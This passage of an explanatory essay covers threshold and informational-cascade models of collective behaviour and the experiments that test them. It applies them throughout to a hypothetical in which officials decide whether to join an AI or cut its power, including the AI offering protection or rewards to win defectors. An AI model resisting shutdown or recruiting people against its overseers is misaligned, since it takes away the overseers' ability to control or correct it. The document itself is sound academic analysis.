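The curve F explains the jump. When the standard deviation is small, few people have low thresholds, so the curve soon drops below the 45-degree line and the riot stops there. A wider spread puts more people at the low end and lifts that part of the curve. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the curve just touches the line. Beyond that, the curve stays above the line until nearly everyone has joined, so the riot keeps growing until then. If the standard deviation keeps increasing, participation eventually falls toward 50, because almost half the people have thresholds too high to be met even if everyone else joins.

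The mean threshold is 25 throughout, so a survey of average attitudes would not reveal the cause. If an agency replaced some of its moderate officials with equal numbers of enthusiasts for the AI and die-hard opponents, average opinion might not change, but the enthusiasts could start a cascade that the moderates would not have started.

### Where the process starts

Schelling and Granovetter used much the same model to answer different questions. As *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains, Schelling asked in 1978 which equilibria exist, and his main finding was that there may be several. Granovetter asked which one a group will reach if nobody has acted yet, and found that a slight change in the group's composition may change the outcome sharply. For the ten officials in the table, Schelling's method yields two stable outcomes, zero and nine, while Granovetter's yields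 only zero because none of the ten will go first.

The right method for the officials depends on how they form their expectations. If they respond only to what colleagues have already done, none of them will give in. But if they all hear that the AI is winning, and each concludes that at least five of the others will give in, they can pass the tipping point before anyone has acted.

Granovetter was skeptical of explanations in which no one acts until enough people expect one another to act. He criticized the sociologist Richard Berk's theory of riots, which takes this form, because he thought it ignored how a riot develops once it has begun. His objection is weaker where a credible public announcement can change everyone's expectations at once.

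### Chance and friendship

Crowds drawn from the same population can behave differently. Granovetter imagines a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. In a crowd with exactly the city's mix, everyone would riot. But a random crowd has about a 37% chance of containing no instigator (a person with a threshold of 0%), in which case nobody riots. It has a further 14% chance of containing one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, in which case only the instigator riots. About half of all crowds would therefore have at most one rioter.

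For this reason a city may have more riots simply because more crowds gather there. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten gatherings has a 65% chance of at least one large riot. Granovetter suggests this may explain Seymour Spilerman's finding that the size of a city's black population was by far the best predictor of its racial disorders in the 1960s. Spilerman had attributed the disorders to the dispositions of individuals, which he thought were much the same from city to city.

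People also pay more attention to some participants than to others. Suppose that a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If they were all strangers, he would stay out. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The rioters then count as 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 and the others as 5 × 2 + 47 = 57. The rioters' weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

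Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated many patterns of friendship in the two crowds of 100. In the crowd where only one person would otherwise riot, friendships seldom raised the number above five or ten. In the crowd where all 100 would otherwise riot, almost any pattern of friendships changed the result, and the most common outcome under most of the conditions he tried was a single rioter. So friendships can matter more than individual preferences, but mainly in groups whose equilibrium is already unstable.

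### What Granovetter assumed

Granovetter assumes that people are rational and have complete information. They know how many others have joined and choose whatever serves them best at that moment. The basic model also assumes that each person has a single threshold, so it excludes someone who joins a riot at 50% participation but leaves at 90% for fear that so large a riot will bring reprisals.

He deliberately doesn't explain where thresholds come from. They partly reflect a person's background, values and job, but they also depend on the situation, so the same person's threshold can change from one riot to the next. The arrival of a large police force may raise most people's thresholds and lower those of a few who welcome a fight. A credible promise of protection, from either the ministry or the AI, would change the official's threshold.

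A person's threshold also doesn't show whether they approve of what they do. Granovetter cites David Matza, who learned only by interviewing delinquent boys that most of them had no great wish to steal cars and didn't think it right. Each went along because the others would despise him if he held back.

People may also hide their participation. Granovetter observes that if those who adopt an unpopular practice keep it secret, others may never learn that participation has passed their thresholds. Officials who secretly helped the AI would not draw in colleagues who were waiting for others to help first.

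The model is hard to test because a threshold is a disposition that nobody can observe before the person acts. A researcher can record how many others had acted before each person did and call that number the threshold, but this only redescribes what happened. In 1977 David Dozier got around this problem using data on when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics predicted their thresholds, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost perfect. But Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, which weakens the result considerably.

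### Random instigators

In Granovetter's model, replacing one person in a hundred can reduce a riot to a broken window, so it may seem hopeless to predict what any group will do. Granovetter thought this sensitivity helped explain why collective behavior so often surprises people. Macy and Evtushenko point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) that the sensitivity depends on treating individuals as perfectly predictable. In Granovetter's model, a person whose threshold is 25% never acts at 24% and always acts at 25%.

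They replaced this rule with a probability of acting,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group now taking part, and m sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. In most of their simulations m is 0.2. Someone with a threshold of 25% then has an even chance of acting when 25% of the group are taking part, a 12% chance when 15% are, and a 0.7% chance when nobody is. Unlike Granovetter, they also allowed people to drop out again.

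Randomness in individual behavior can make a group's behavior more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko tested this with 100 random groups of 100 people, whose thresholds were drawn from the normal distribution at Granovetter's critical point. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached full participation, usually within 25 rounds. People acted before reaching their thresholds often enough to carry each group past the gaps where it would otherwise have stopped. The smooth shape of the probability curve was not responsible, because the same thing happened when the researchers kept a sharp threshold but gave everyone a 3% chance of doing the opposite of what it required.

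Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as they had been with fixed thresholds. This is because one missing person leaves a bigger gap in a small group, and fewer people are available to fill it by acting before their thresholds are met.

Randomness can lead to partial rather than full participation. Macy and Evtushenko also took Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd and removed one person at random. With fixed thresholds, participation stopped at the gap this left, which could be anywhere from almost nobody to almost everybody. With randomness, the groups moved toward about half participation, and the results varied less.

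Macy and Evtushenko then looked at groups with too few instigators to get started. With fixed thresholds, these groups fail every time. With randomness, a few people sometimes act without the company they would normally need, and others follow. The researchers call this spontaneous instigation and suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Kuran attributes to preference falsification in his model of revolution. In these groups, randomness makes success more likely but the outcome harder to predict. It never stopped a cascade that would have succeeded with fixed thresholds. The makeup of the group is therefore the more likely cause when a movement unexpectedly fails, while an unexpected success is more likely to result from somebody acting out of character.

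These results weaken Granovetter's claim that small differences in a group's composition decide what happens, at least for large groups with a strong interest in acting and time to wait. His point that average preferences don't determine the outcome still holds for small groups that must decide quickly. The officials who could cut the AI's power might be such a group, since a few dozen people may control the relevant switches.

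The evidence comes entirely from simulations, and it depends on an assumption that may not hold for the officials. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people choose again in every round, and someone who acts alone in one round can stop in the next without penalty. An official who openly sided with the AI too early might immediately lose her job. If the ministry removed each lone defector before another appeared, there might never be enough of them at the same time to bring in the rest, even after a hundred rounds.

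## Where the two explanations part and how to tell them apart

A person in an informational cascade also behaves as if she had a threshold. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, in the simple model, an official needs to know only how many more of her colleagues have joined than refused. If her engineers send an unfavorable report, she refuses when the numbers are equal, tosses a coin when the joiners lead by one and joins when they lead by two. If the report is favorable, she joins when the numbers are equal and refuses when the joiners are two behind.

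An observer who couldn't see these reports would think some officials were bold and others timid. Granovetter traced such differences to what people stand to gain or lose. In the cascade model, everyone stands to gain or lose the same amount, and only their evidence differs.

The two kinds of threshold differ slightly because, in a cascade, refusals are evidence against joining. If ten colleagues have joined and ten have refused, the evidence cancels out and the official has only her own information to go on. But if she fears acting alone, the ten who joined still give her some protection. An observer can use this difference only if he can tell people who have refused from people who haven't yet chosen.

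### One rule and three routes

Both explanations fit a single decision rule. Let n be the share of people who have joined one side in a struggle. A person should join when

q(n) · b(n) > c(n),

where q is the chance that the side wins, b is her reward for having joined if it does, and c is the expected cost of joining. The reward includes only what she would miss by staying out. If a victory would benefit everyone equally, that benefit gives her no reason to join.

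In the 1992 cascade model, b is always 1 and c is always ½, so other people's choices can affect her decision only through q. In Granovetter's riot, c falls as the crowd grows because the police can't arrest everyone.

The number of joiners can enter the rule in three ways. It can be evidence about q, if people join because they have learned something about who will win. It can be a cause of q, if each new supporter makes the side stronger. Or it can change b or c, for example by making punishment less likely. The first is an informational effect, and the other two are payoff externalities.

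The table shows how alike the results can look. Rewards and costs are in arbitrary units.

| How other people's joining matters | q(n) | b(n) | c(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is evidence about who will win | 0.2 + 0.6n | 10 | 5 |
| It helps the side to win | 0.2 + 0.6n | 10 | 5 |
| It raises the reward | 0.5 | 4 + 12n | 5 |
| It lowers the cost | 0.5 | 10 | 8 − 6n |

In every row, the expected gain from joining is 6n − 3. All four people have a threshold of 50%, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them choose. The first two rows have identical numbers, although they describe different situations. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that a lottery had forced the earlier joiners to join. Their joining would then be no evidence about who will win, but it would help the side just as much.

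The cost of joining often depends on q as well, because the winners may punish those who backed the losers. Suppose joining costs k at once and a further L if the side loses. Then c = k + (1 − q)L, and a person should join when q is greater than (k + L)/(b + L). Good news about the side's chances lowers the expected cost of joining it. The cost also includes a payoff externality if c would change with n while q stayed the same.

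### Tests that separate the routes

The rule implies four tests, each of which changes one part of the situation and leaves the rest alone.

| Change in the situation | If joining is only evidence | If joining helps the side win | If joining changes the reward or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows everything the earlier joiners knew | She stops following them | She still follows | She still follows |
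| Nobody will ever learn what she chose | She still follows | She still follows | She stops if the reward or cost depends on being seen |
| A hundredth person joins | Little or no effect | May matter as much as the second | May matter as much as the second |
| She expects others to join later | No effect | Matters | Matters if the payoff depends on the final number |

The test of shared knowledge is a practical version of imagining that the official already has all the available information. A researcher could give two groups of officials the same file of reports, and tell one group that ten colleagues had joined after reading it and the other that forty had. If more people joined in the second group, a payoff externality would be the natural explanation, though they might instead have joined because they thought their colleagues had understood the file better. To rule this out, the file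 would also have to include the colleagues' reasoning.

Secrecy removes punishment, praise and reputation but leaves the evidence intact. If people stop following once nobody can identify them, they were probably responding to one of these pressures. If they continue, they may be following the evidence, but they may also have another reason to match others. A fax machine is useful only if the people you send faxes to have one, even if nobody else knows you own it. A voter may like having backed the winner even in a secret ballot. Continued following under secrecy can therefore count strongly against an explanation based on sanctions, but it can't establish an informational cascade.

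In the simple cascade model, the hundredth joiner adds no evidence, because he would have joined whatever his own signal was. Where joiners protect one another, he may add as much protection as the second joiner did, or more if he makes the crowd too large for the police to handle. But whether later joiners still sway people is an imperfect test, because the answer also depends on what people believe about one another. Someone who cares only about evidence will be swayed more by one hundred joiners than by two if she wrongly thinks they all decided independently. Protection can also level off, for instance once a crowd is too large to arrest.

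Expected future joining is a cleaner test, since people who haven't chosen yet can't have revealed anything by their choices. Suppose the official learns that, under a rule adopted long ago, thirty colleagues chosen by lot must join next week. She learns nothing from this about who would win as things stand. If it makes her more willing to join, she must care about the number of people joining itself. A forecast that thirty colleagues will choose to join is harder to interpret, because the forecaster may know their reasons, which could include evidence about who will win.

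Some payoff externalities, however, depend only on earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish these from externalities that also depend on later choices. Someone joining a queue has to wait for the people ahead of her but not for those behind. Someone who dislikes a crowded restaurant cares about both earlier and later arrivals. A person who ignores how many others are expected to join may therefore still have a threshold based on how many already have.

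In *Adoption with Social Learning and Network Externalities*, Fafchamps, Söderbom and van den Boogart (2022) used another test, looking at what happened after people adopted a service for transferring prepaid airtime between mobile phones. Contacts' use should keep affecting a person's own use after she adopts if it makes the service more useful to her, but not if she only learns about the service from them. People were much more likely to adopt when their contacts' use increased, but after that their own use was not correlated with their contacts' use. Fafchamps and colleagues therefore favored social learning. Part of what people learned, however, may have been simply that the service existed, which doesn't require inferring its quality from other people's choices.

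### The shape of the adoption curve

Often nobody has run such a test, and the only data are an adoption curve, which plots how many people had adopted something by each date. The economist H. Peyton Young's *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009) shows that contagion, social influence and social learning leave different patterns of acceleration in this curve. A researcher can use these patterns to tell the three apart even if people differ greatly in their costs, beliefs and contacts, and without knowing much about how they differ.

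In an earlier version of the paper, which derives the main results, Young starts with people who adopt for their own reasons but after a delay. The number of new adopters then falls steadily from the start, because the quickest people adopt first and fewer remain. If adoption accelerates at any point, delay alone cannot explain it.

Under contagion, a person adopts on coming into contact with an adopter or on hearing about the innovation from an outside source, such as an advertisement. Let p be the share who have adopted so far. If everybody is alike, the rate of new adoption is

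dp/dt = (λp + γ)(1 − p),

where λ measures the influence of earlier adopters and γ that of outside sources. Dividing the rate by p(1 − p) gives λ + γ/p, which falls as p rises. Young proves that this ratio always falls under contagion, however much λ and γ vary from person to person, provided that outside sources have some influence. One consequence is that contagion can't accelerate after half the population has adopted.

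What Young calls social influence is the threshold model. If F(p) is the share of people whose thresholds are p or less, and λ now measures how quickly people act once their thresholds are met, then

dp/dt = λ[F(p) − p].

The flow of new adopters grows at a proportional rate of λ[f(p) − 1], where f(p) is the density of thresholds at participation level p, so the acceleration of the adoption curve depends on how thresholds are distributed. If thresholds become more common as p rises from zero, adoption must either slow down at first or grow faster than exponentially. In one of Young's examples, thresholds have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. As participation rises from zero to 10%, the density rises from about 2.4 to 4, and the proportional growth rate of the flow roughly doubles.

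In Young's model of social learning, people watch how well the innovation has worked for those who have it. Someone who adopted years ago has produced more evidence than someone who adopted yesterday, so what counts is the total experience of all adopters to date, r, which is the area under the adoption curve. The equation becomes

dp/dt = λ[F(r) − p],

where F(r) is the share of people whom that much experience would persuade. Such a process always slows down at first. It begins with optimists who need no persuading. Their numbers soon run down, while the evidence they produce builds up slowly because there are so few of them. Later it may accelerate very fast.

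This initial slowdown is not a sign of an informational cascade. In a cascade, people see only what others chose, not how those choices turned out, and Young treats such models separately. The 1992 model also fixes the order in which people choose but not how long each takes, so it doesn't imply any particular adoption curve.

Hybrid corn is the standard example in this field. In the published article, Young illustrates his approach with a 1943 study of its spread by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. In the earlier version, he discusses work by the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that adoption accelerated very strongly in its early phases. Delay alone can't explain that acceleration. Social learning could, though at first it seems unable to, because farmers try a new seed once per growing season and their neighbors see the results only at harvest. The evidence therefore arrives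 in annual batches rather than continuously, and Young notes that learning from batches can produce strong acceleration from the start.

Young warns that these patterns cannot single out one family of models and cannot replace good data on individuals. His equations assume a large population in which people meet at random, so they would be of little use for a few dozen officials who know one another. Learning and threshold models also become harder to tell apart if people weigh recent evidence much more heavily than old evidence, because the total experience of past adopters then matters less and the current number of adopters matters more.

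His most serious reservation is that something outside the group may drive the whole process. If the price of a product falls steadily and each buyer buys once it reaches what she is willing to pay, sales can follow almost any curve even though no buyer pays attention to the others. Officials might join the AI in the same way, each when its successes convinced her that resistance was useless. Their numbers could rise as steeply as in any cascade.

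### The reflection problem

Data on individuals do not necessarily solve this difficulty. The economist Charles Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examined what a researcher can infer from similar behavior within a group. He called the difficulty the reflection problem, because a group's average behavior partly reflects the individual behavior the researcher is trying to explain.

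In a lecture, Manski (2006) describes the basic choice as between endogenous effects, in which people respond to how common a behavior is in their group, and correlated effects, in which they behave alike because they face similar environments. People may also respond to the characteristics of the group's members. In Manski's example, a teenager deciding whether to leave school might be influenced by how many of her schoolmates drop out, or by how poor their families are, regardless of how many drop out.

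A simple version of the equation in Manski's 1991 working paper shows why these possibilities are hard to separate. Suppose each person's support for a side is

y = βm + γz,

where m is the average support in her group, z is something that affects her directly, and β and γ are the strengths of the two effects. Suppose also that z is the same for everyone in a group, such as the number of defeats that all the officials in one ministry have witnessed. Since the members are then alike, their average support equals each member's support, and solving the equation gives

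y = γz / (1 − β).

Data on support and defeats reveal only the ratio γ/(1 − β). If support rises by ten percentage points with each defeat, the officials may be ignoring one another completely (γ = 10, β = 0). Each defeat could equally have a direct effect of only two points, which mutual influence multiplies by five (γ = 2, β = 0.8). More observations of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

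Manski's other main finding is that a researcher who doesn't know in advance whom people compare themselves with cannot discover it from their behavior, or even establish that social influence exists, because any pattern of behavior is consistent with people copying others exactly like themselves. When the groups are known, a researcher can measure influence in Manski's linear model only if the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to those that affect behavior directly. The method fails if one set fully determines the other or if the two are unrelated.

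*Reflection Problem*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions three ways around the problem: knowing how long the group's behavior takes to affect the individual, knowing that the effect follows a particular nonlinear form, and having an instrument, which is something that influences a person only through the group. For example, an offer of immunity to one department might serve as an instrument for studying officials in the department next door, if the offer did not affect their own prospects. But researchers seldom have such information.

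Solving the reflection problem and measuring β would show that people influence one another, but not by which of the three routes. Manski's endogenous effects include residents who leave when their neighbors do, people who copy better-informed people, and members of a group who fear punishment for breaking its norms. The four tests are still needed to identify the route.

### When both forces operate

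In a bank run, for example, other people's choices affect both what a person believes and what she stands to gain. *Social Learning with Coordination Motives* (2015) describes the theoretical literature on this combination as rather small.

Bikhchandani and colleagues add a payoff externality to the simple cascade model. Each person gains a small bonus, ε, for every earlier person who made the same choice and loses ε for every one who made the opposite choice. When the second person's signal contradicts the first person's choice, even a tiny bonus makes her copy him instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after her does the same. If signals are right 75% of the time, the crowd is right 75% of the time instead of 81%, because its behavior reflects only the first person's signal.

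The bonus also grows with the crowd. If ε is 0.01 and only a few people have joined, the bonus is small compared with the 1 that a person earns for choosing correctly. Once the joiners' lead exceeds fifty, the bonus is large enough that a person would join even if she were certain that joining was the wrong choice. A crowd that began by following evidence would then be staying together for a different reason, but an observer would see no change.

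*Social Learning with Coordination Motives* presents a more favorable model, in which people who care about matching one another are more likely to conform but also more likely to choose correctly. The paper reports that the few experiments combining social learning with a motive to match others point the same way. The results may differ from those of the model with the bonus because, in that model, a person gains only by matching those who came before her. If she also gains by matching those who come later, and expects them to end up with good evidence, she has a reason to pay attention to the truth rather than copy the first person.

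The two forces oppose each other when a choice becomes less attractive as more people make it. For example, if supporters of a winning side have to divide a fixed reward, b falls as n rises. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model of queues by Veeraraghavan and Debo in which a long line suggests that the service is good but also means a longer wait. People ignore their own information and join the longer queue while the difference in length is small. When the difference is large enough, the extra wait outweighs the evidence of better service.

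Opposition of this kind can improve learning. In a model by Erik Eyster and co-authors, discussed in the same review, each person who chooses an option makes it slightly less rewarding for the next. A cascade begins, as usual, when one option leads by two. As more people choose that option, it becomes less rewarding, until someone whose signal favors the other option would switch but someone whose signal favors the leading one would not. The next person's choice then reveals her signal, and learning resumes until another cascade begins on stronger evidence.

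People in this model eventually ignore their own signals for good, which puts them in an informational cascade, but they don't form a herd because they don't all choose the same option. Suppose that being right is worth 1 and each earlier user of an option lowers its value by 0.1. Even a person who is almost certain which option is right will choose the other one if the right one leads by more than ten users. From some point on, people alternate between the two, which keeps the lead near ten. If the reduction in value depends on the *share* of people who chose an option rather than their number, it can't grow without limit, and when it is small the usual cascades and herds still occur.

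Whether the two forces reinforce each other depends on how n affects the difference between joining and staying out, which is not the same as whether joining benefits other people. *Peer Effects and Externalities in Technology Adoption* examined the spread of a mobile platform for community reporting in sixteen Ugandan villages and found that people's contacts influenced adoption, though not in every village network. In its formal model, this influence helps to spread technologies that mainly benefit the user, such as farming practices, but is less effective for innovations with large benefits for others. The decision rule suggests one possible reason. A neighbor's adoption may convince a villager that the platform works, but if his report will get a broken well repaired for the whole village, it may also leave her with less reason to use the platform herself.

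## What people do in experiments

In a laboratory, researchers control what each person knows and what each choice pays, so they can study whether people follow a crowd to learn from it or because they gain by agreeing. In most cascade experiments, people gain nothing by agreeing. In tipping experiments, they usually do, and they can learn little from others' choices except how those others are likely to choose next.

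### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt devised the standard cascade experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Urn A contains two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B contains two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenter picks an urn at random and keeps the choice secret. The first participant privately draws a ball and guesses aloud which urn it came from. Each later participant hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see the balls, then privately draws a ball from the same urn and guesses. Anyone who names the right urn earns a fixed sum, whatever the others guess.

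Each ball is a private signal that is right two times in three. If people guess according to their own ball when the odds are even, two initial guesses of A put the odds on A at 4 to 1. A cascade then begins, because a third person who draws a *b* should still guess A, at odds of 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%).

Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds in which the early guesses favored one urn clearly enough for a cascade to be possible. Participants earned nothing for agreement itself, so inferring from other people's choices seems to be enough to produce uniform behavior. However, this design can't rule out that some participants also felt awkward about contradicting the others.

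### How much evidence people need

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. He grouped decisions in which participants in the same experiment had seen the same earlier guesses and received the same signal, then estimated how often the signal was wrong in each group. Where it was wrong more often than right, most participants still followed it. The average participant went against their signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

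In *The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post about this sample of 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, Hanson suggests that people are reluctant to copy others partly because it makes them look unsure of their own information and judgment. In *Not Learning from Others* (2022, revised January 2026), Conlon, Mani and colleagues studied pairs of people who each gathered information and could share it with each other. Participants gave less weight to what their partners had found than to what they had found themselves. The reluctance therefore can't be due only to the difficulty of working out what people know from what they do.

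Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's article, argue that he overstated people's reluctance to follow others. He used the balls that participants happened to draw to estimate which guesses would have earned more. But participants knew only what the urns contained, and a sensible guess depended on that. In four of the experimental treatments, his method implied that even the first person might do better to guess against her own ball, which can't be right when she has no other information. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to simulated players who understood the evidence correctly and made only random errors, and these players also appeared reluctant to follow others.

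They then repeated the analysis using the true accuracy of the signals and a slightly different collection of experiments. Participants went against their own signal 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They followed it 92% of the time when they should have. Participants became more likely than not to go against their own signal once the probability that it was wrong passed about 61%, compared with Weizsäcker's 68%.

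These estimates lead to different predictions about whether a cascade starts in the urn game. When a third person has heard two guesses against her own ball, there is a 67% probability that the ball is misleading. By Weizsäcker's estimate, she is slightly more likely to trust her ball than to join the others, but by the corrected estimate she is more likely to join them.

If everyone followed their own ball even when the odds against it were 2 to 1, the third person's guess would still reveal her ball, and a cascade would begin only when one urn led by three guesses. The crowd would then be right eight times in nine instead of four times in five. Her stubbornness would reduce her own chance of being right but help everyone who chose later, as in Bernardo and Welch's model of overconfident people.

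Weizsäcker shows in an online appendix that when all the earlier guesses agree, people near the front of the line mostly follow their own signals, while people further back learn from others fairly quickly. In the simple cascade model, this difference should not arise, because the tenth person has no more to go on than the third. But real people don't always follow, so each further matching guess still reveals something. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues likewise conclude that people do better after unanimous guesses because the evidence is more valuable, and that it is no easier to interpret. If officials behave the same way, the tenth colleague to join will still add some evidence, which is one more reason not to treat the influence of later joiners as proof of a payoff externality.

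Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe participants as moderately successful at learning from others. When people should have gone against their own signals, they earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned, compared with 93% when they should have followed their signals. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses are right half the time. If the best choice is right two times in three, guessing at random earns 75% as much as the best choice.

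In another experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias toward people's own signals. They favor designs that give participants experience with many different situations, so practice may have reduced the bias. An official who decides only once whether to cut the power would get no practice, so her reluctance to follow others might be closer to what Weizsäcker found.

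### Traders and students

In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) compared 54 students from the University of Maryland with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds of the urn game, guessing in a new random order each round. In some sessions, a correct guess earned a student $1 and a professional $4. In others, participants started with a sum of money and lost the same amounts for wrong guesses.

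In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, the earlier guesses should have led a person to ignore her own ball. Students ignored their own ball in 61% of these cases and professionals in 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups also named the right urn about equally often.

The professionals had some reason to be cautious about following the others. The third person's 67% assumes that the first two people never make mistakes, and mistakes make their guesses weaker evidence. Alevy and colleagues estimated how often people made mistakes and recalculated the probability. For a student who had heard two guesses against her ball, it fell to 59%. For a professional, it fell to 51%, so following the others was hardly better than tossing a coin. The official would likewise have less reason to follow colleagues who might have panicked or misread their reports.

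Professionals were also much more likely to join a cascade if even the least reliable of their predecessors had a good record of sound guesses. Students were, if anything, less likely to join in that case. Between the first three rounds and the last three, professionals' rate of joining wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2%, and their rate of joining correct ones rose from 24% to 46%. Students' rates didn't change significantly.

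Among the 28 traders who described how they worked, those who held positions overnight were far less likely to join cascades than day traders. The sample is too small to conclude much from, but the difference suggests that professional habits affect how readily people follow others.

Students and professionals in the Chicago experiment joined a cascade in 245 decisions, and 55 of those decisions were for the wrong urn. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review cites the experiment as a case in which investors followed the incorrect actions of others instead of their own signals, but this was not the usual result.

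Some groups used urns that made the evidence harder to interpret. The researchers added four *a* balls to each urn, so that urn A held six *a*'s and one *b*, and urn B held five *a*'s and two *b*'s. Drawing an *a* then multiplies the odds on urn A by only 1.2, while drawing a *b* doubles the odds on urn B. If people have drawn three *a*'s and two *b*'s, urn B is the better guess, with a probability of about 70%, even though most of the balls drawn are *a*'s.

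Many participants seem to have simply counted. In cases like this, where counting gives the wrong answer, participants made the choice that follows from Bayes' rule only 44% of the time, compared with 81% in the other cases with these urns. With the same urns, 12% of the cascades that professionals joined were wrong, compared with 25% for students.

The official could make the same mistake if she counted the colleagues who had joined and ignored the quality of their information. Three colleagues' vague impressions that the AI is winning may be weaker evidence than one engineer's clear report that it is losing.

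### Copying people who know no more

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested whether people benefit from watching others who have no extra information. Participants made repeated decisions with access to a public set of data, and in one of the two settings they could also see what others had chosen. People who could see those choices made the best choice more often, even though the choices added no information about which option was best.

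One possible explanation is that people who had trouble interpreting the data copied those who interpreted it well. If so, the test of shared knowledge can mislead in practice unless people see each other's reasoning as well as the same evidence.

### Tipping a small society

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues studied a case in which people gain only by matching others. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, participants met in pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and suggested a name for it. A pair earned money if both people chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. After repeated rounds with changing partners, each group settled on one name.

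The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. These committed minorities made up about 15% to 35% of the members, depending on the group. Minorities smaller than about 25% failed to change the convention, while larger ones succeeded.

Someone who wants to match her next partner should switch only if she expects more than half of the others to use the new name. The group can still tip at 25%, well below any individual's threshold, because people meet different partners and some will happen to meet several confederates in a short time. Suppose each person goes by her last five partners and switches when at least three of them used the new name. If nobody else has switched, her chance of switching is about 10% when 25% of the group are confederates, and less than 3% when 15% are. Those who switch then expose others to the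 new name.

The 25% figure depends on how the game was set up. Participants had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it. Officials deciding whether to help an AI would care a great deal about which side prevailed, and a minority on the other side could be just as committed.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gave people a reason to prefer one outcome. Participants' preferences gradually shifted until an established norm harmed the group, but anyone who abandoned it had to weigh the benefit against the loss from failing to match the others. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm.

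A penalty for being different can keep a bad norm in place. Suppose people meet in pairs, the new behavior gives each person 1 more than the old one, and a person loses 2 whenever her partner behaves differently. If a share n of the others have switched, a person who switches gains 1 but loses 2(1 − n) on average, while a person who doesn't switch loses 2n. Switching is better when n is more than one quarter. If the penalty doubles to 4, the threshold rises to three eighths. In either case, nobody wants to switch first, even though everybody could be better off after the change.

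Groups often kept harmful norms even when their members chose the penalty for nonconformity, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned such norms when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The people who started a change tended to dislike conformity more than others did and to be more willing to take risks. These results fit Granovetter's account of instigators fairly well and also support Schelling's emphasis on expectations. If many of the officials who had sided with the AI privately wanted to leave it, each might stay because she didn't know the others felt the same way.

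### Changing only the payoffs

Experimenters can compare the two reasons for following a crowd by changing what people earn in a cascade game while keeping the evidence the same. *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reports an internet experiment of this kind with more than 6,000 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm. The experiment added several kinds of payoff externality to the game, such as network effects and an advantage for moving first.

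Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated Anderson and Holt's experiment and then tried two other ways of paying people. One paid participants when the majority of their group named the right urn, and the other paid them for agreeing with the majority. Paying for agreement made people more likely to follow the early guesses, so their own guesses revealed less about what they had drawn. People were more likely to reveal their draws when they were paid for the majority being right.

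Paying participants to agree has much the same effect as the small bonus in the extended cascade model. It gives the second person a reason to copy the first guess even when her own ball contradicts it. But if her pay depends on whether the majority is right, she can gain by naming the urn her ball favors, because later participants then learn about her ball and may avoid a mistake.

A ministry's unanimity would be better evidence of who was winning if its officials cared only about being right than if they also gained by agreeing with one another. A superior who wanted to learn what they knew could ask for their reports in private or reward them for the accuracy of the ministry's overall judgment. A promise by the AI to reward everyone on the larger side could bring more officials over, but it would make their choices less informative.

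### Higher stakes and real enemies

These experiments involved small amounts of money. A professional in Chicago could win or lose at most $60 over 15 rounds, whereas the official might lose her job, her freedom or her life. People may think more carefully when more is at stake, but they may also be more frightened. The Chicago results give little reason to expect that experience and larger payments would make people follow the cascade model closely. Professionals, whose payments were four times as large as the students', made the choice that follows from Bayes' rule in 75% of their decisions, compared with 81% for students.

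Participants in the urn game also knew how accurate everyone's signals were. The official would have to guess how much her colleagues knew, and she could follow them too readily or not readily enough. The professionals in Chicago could learn over several rounds whose guesses to trust. Officials would have no track record to judge their colleagues by if nobody had been through a struggle with an AI before.

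In the cascade experiments, people played in a fixed order, so nobody could choose to wait and see what others did. Officials might all delay and then act together, as in Zhang's model. In the naming game, people chose repeatedly and could easily return to the old name. An official who had openly cut the power, or openly refused to, might be unable to reverse the decision.

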